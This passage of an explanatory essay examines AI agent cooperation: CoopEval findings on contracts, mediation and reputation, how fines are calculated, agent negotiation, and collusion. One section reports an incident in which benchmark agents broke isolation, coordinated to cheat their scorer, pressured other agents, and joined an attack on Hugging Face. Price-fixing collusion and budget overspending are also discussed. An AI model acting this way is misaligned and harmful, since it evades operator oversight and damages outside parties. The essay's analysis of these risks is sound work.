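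Theory doesn't predict the ranking in the table. *CoopEval* proves that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the long-record version of reputation, as long as δ is high enough in the mechanisms that involve further rounds. Constant defection is also an equilibrium under each. The differences must therefore come from how well the models found and kept to the cooperative equilibrium.

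### Why contracts and mediation did best

In a repeated game, cooperating makes sense only if a player expects the partner to reciprocate and the game to last. A good contract makes both expectations unnecessary, because cooperating becomes the better move in the current round whatever the partner does.

A good mediator can let players delegate without risking the sucker's payoff. One such mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players who delegate earn 3 each. If one delegates and the other stays out and defects, both earn 1, as they would have without a mediator.

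The models could usually write such rules themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. The players need only one good proposal, since they can vote for it. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

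The experimenters also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, the average fell from 7 to 2 percent. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to 99 or 100 percent as the models that cooperated badly lost users. That is encouraging for the long run, but a deployer today still faces a mixed population that includes those models. The simulation also covered only six existing models and did not allow for new ones built to exploit the rest.

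Contracts can also leave an agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. The margins of error are large because each combination ran only three times, but *CoopEval* also describes Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. An agent that accepts bad terms can lose to its partner even when the partner honors the contract.

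### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

When agents change partners, punishing a defector depends on new partners who read its record and are willing to act on it. They also have to interpret the record correctly, since a recorded defection may have been unprovoked or a justified response to another agent's defection.

The models were bad at using reputation to sustain cooperation. Their written reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions under reputation and never appealed to reciprocity. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record did little to encourage cooperation. Once a few defections were on record, cooperation could hardly recover.

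The models did worse with more information, as the table shows, and with a longer expected future. In the prisoner's dilemma with the short record, they achieved 54 percent of the possible gain at δ = 0.7, 41 percent at 0.8 and 32 percent at 0.9, the opposite of what theory predicts. *CoopEval* did not test rating systems that state explicitly which behaviour counts as good, and these might work better. Until someone shows that they do, a marketplace rating is weak protection when L is large.

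### Working out a fine

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a player who defects pays a fine F to its partner. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 − F and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better when F > 2. If the partner defects, the player receives F either way. Defecting then earns 1 − F + F = 1 and cooperating earns 0 + F, so cooperating is better when F > 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better move whatever the partner does.

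With a fine of 3, one player's points look like this:

| Player's move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | 2 | 1 |

With this fine, a cooperator earns 3 whether its partner cooperates or defects. The fine discourages defection and fully compensates the victim, so the player no longer needs to predict what its partner will do. This matters because some agents, such as Claude Sonnet 4, hardly respond to changes in the payoffs. A fine might not change such an agent's behaviour, but it would still compensate the victim.

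The fine has to grow with the stakes. If every payoff is ten times larger, defecting on a cooperator gains 20 points instead of 2, and a fine of 3 leaves the defector with 47 points, compared with 30 from cooperating. When every payoff is multiplied by λ, the fine must exceed 2λ. The easiest way to ensure this is to set the fine as a share of the deal's value, which in this game means more than two thirds of what each side earns from mutual cooperation. That share has to be recalculated if the payoffs change relative to one another. If only the temptation payoff rises, from 5 to 9, the fine must exceed 6.

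Partial compensation also helps. In the deal with g = 1 and L = 99, suppose the partner pays a deposit of 90, which the buyer receives if the partner defects. The buyer's loss falls to 9, the break-even chance of defection rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the number of clean runs needed falls from 299 to 29.

### What enforcement requires

In *CoopEval*, software recorded every move and transferred the points without fail. Outside an experiment, someone has to establish that a defection took place, which is easy for a missing payment and hard for careless work. Someone also has to collect the fine. An agent owns nothing, so the money must come from the person or firm behind it, who may be insolvent, abroad or impossible to identify. A deposit paid in advance to a third party that neither side controls avoids this problem. The owner must also have authorised the agent to make binding agreements.

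Imperfect enforcement raises the necessary fine. Suppose the enforcer catches a defection with probability d and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability f. Defecting then adds (d − f)F to a player's expected fines, so the condition becomes

(d − f)F > 2λ.

If the enforcer catches 80 percent of defections and wrongly fines 5 percent of cooperators, the fine must exceed 2.67 at λ = 1. But larger fines do more harm when they are wrongly imposed, and an agent can defect by accident. If the harness records unreadable replies as defections, the enforcer would fine agents for formatting errors.

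A promise between agents is not a contract in this sense because it is not binding. *CoopEval* leaves out non-binding messages because defection still gives a higher payoff after any promise, at least in a single round.

Enforcement is worth paying for only if it costs no more than g. For small deals, splitting the exchange into instalments may be cheaper. If the buyer pays in ten equal parts and stops after the first missed delivery, it can lose at most about 9.9 instead of 99, and the break-even chance of defection rises to about 9 percent. A more forgiving strategy would avoid ending the deal over a mistake but would put another instalment at risk. The last instalment should be small because the seller loses no later payment by defecting on it.

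### Agents in trade and negotiation

Firms already use AI agents to negotiate deals. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and a recent international competition ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. In Project Deal, an experiment at Anthropic, employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings without a person approving each step. The more capable agents systematically sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

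This kind of loss can occur without any agent breaking an agreement, so a forecast of cooperation and defection would miss it. The loss is smaller than L but may occur in every deal.

The deployer's own agent can also cause the loss. *BazaarBench* (2026), a test of marketplaces run by agents, counts completed trades separately from trades that kept to the user's limits, because an agent can close a deal by overspending. It also separates failed attempts from failures that reached another trader or became part of a completed sale. This distinction matters because ordinary code in the harness can reject an offer above the budget before the other side sees it, whatever the model does.

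Market rules designed for self-interested people work only partly for agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared ways of pairing participants according to their preferences. The results were closer to what the designers intended under strategy-proof rules, which make it best for each participant to report its preferences honestly, whatever the others do. This fits the success of contracts, which also spare the agent from guessing what its partner will do. But the models differed in how rationally they played, and some of the rules may have been too complicated for them. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers. Prices and trades in human markets of this kind tend to approach the competitive equilibrium, but the agents' markets did so less well.

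### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale when nobody wanted them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat the program that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research published it in August after six days at OpenAI.

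Some agents volunteered to run experiments that risked ruining their own task but would help all the other agents. Others tried to recruit agents that had little budget left, sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. Wijk and colleagues saw no apparent attempts to free-ride. Agents that discovered the message board often took on a share of the work without considering whether it would help their own task.

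This looks like the opposite of the near-total defection in *CoopEval*'s single-round games, but the payoffs were different too. Many of the tasks were impossible, and many agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Such an agent had almost nothing to lose by cooperating. Altruism also wasn't the usual reason for joining the attack. An automated analysis of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at its peak found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 21 showed a wish to help peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues did not check those classifications closely, and they relied on AI agents for much of their analysis.

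But some agents did give up a real chance of success, and nobody knows why. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from the sociologist Or Rubin, which are that training makes models agreeable and so easy to pressure, that models have absorbed human stories of solidarity, or that developers have rewarded groups of agents for shared results. The third has some support because a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaboration in some cases.

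The incident combines several of the forecasting problems above. The agents had a channel the operator had not planned for, so tests of isolated agents would not have covered the conditions that mattered. About 95 percent of them were copies of one model, and they behaved alike. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

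The agents cooperated successfully as a group, and their cooperation seriously harmed Hugging Face. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides multi-agent failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with shared goals fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to work together; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Its risk factors include commitment and trust, network effects, and selection pressures, all of which this section also describes as ways to get agents to cooperate.

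Price-fixing is the standard example of collusion. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperation" means charging customers more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two sellers together earn 4 points more by keeping prices high than they would in a price war. Customers pay for that gain, and g and L don't include the customers' losses.

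The same mechanisms can support this kind of cooperation. *CoopEval* describes its traveler's dilemma as two sellers setting prices, although the models saw only abstract numbers. Contracts raised the players' share of the possible gain in that game from 6 to 71 percent. In a real market, that would mean the sellers had found a way to keep prices up. The researchers warn that their methods could support collusion.

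Before making cooperation easier, a deployer should therefore ask where the gain comes from. If a supplier delivers on time and a buyer pays, both can gain without anyone else losing. If the agents represent competing sellers, their operator should want them to defect, and should keep their messages and records separate. OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate despite being separated, which is a reason to monitor prices as well as communication channels.
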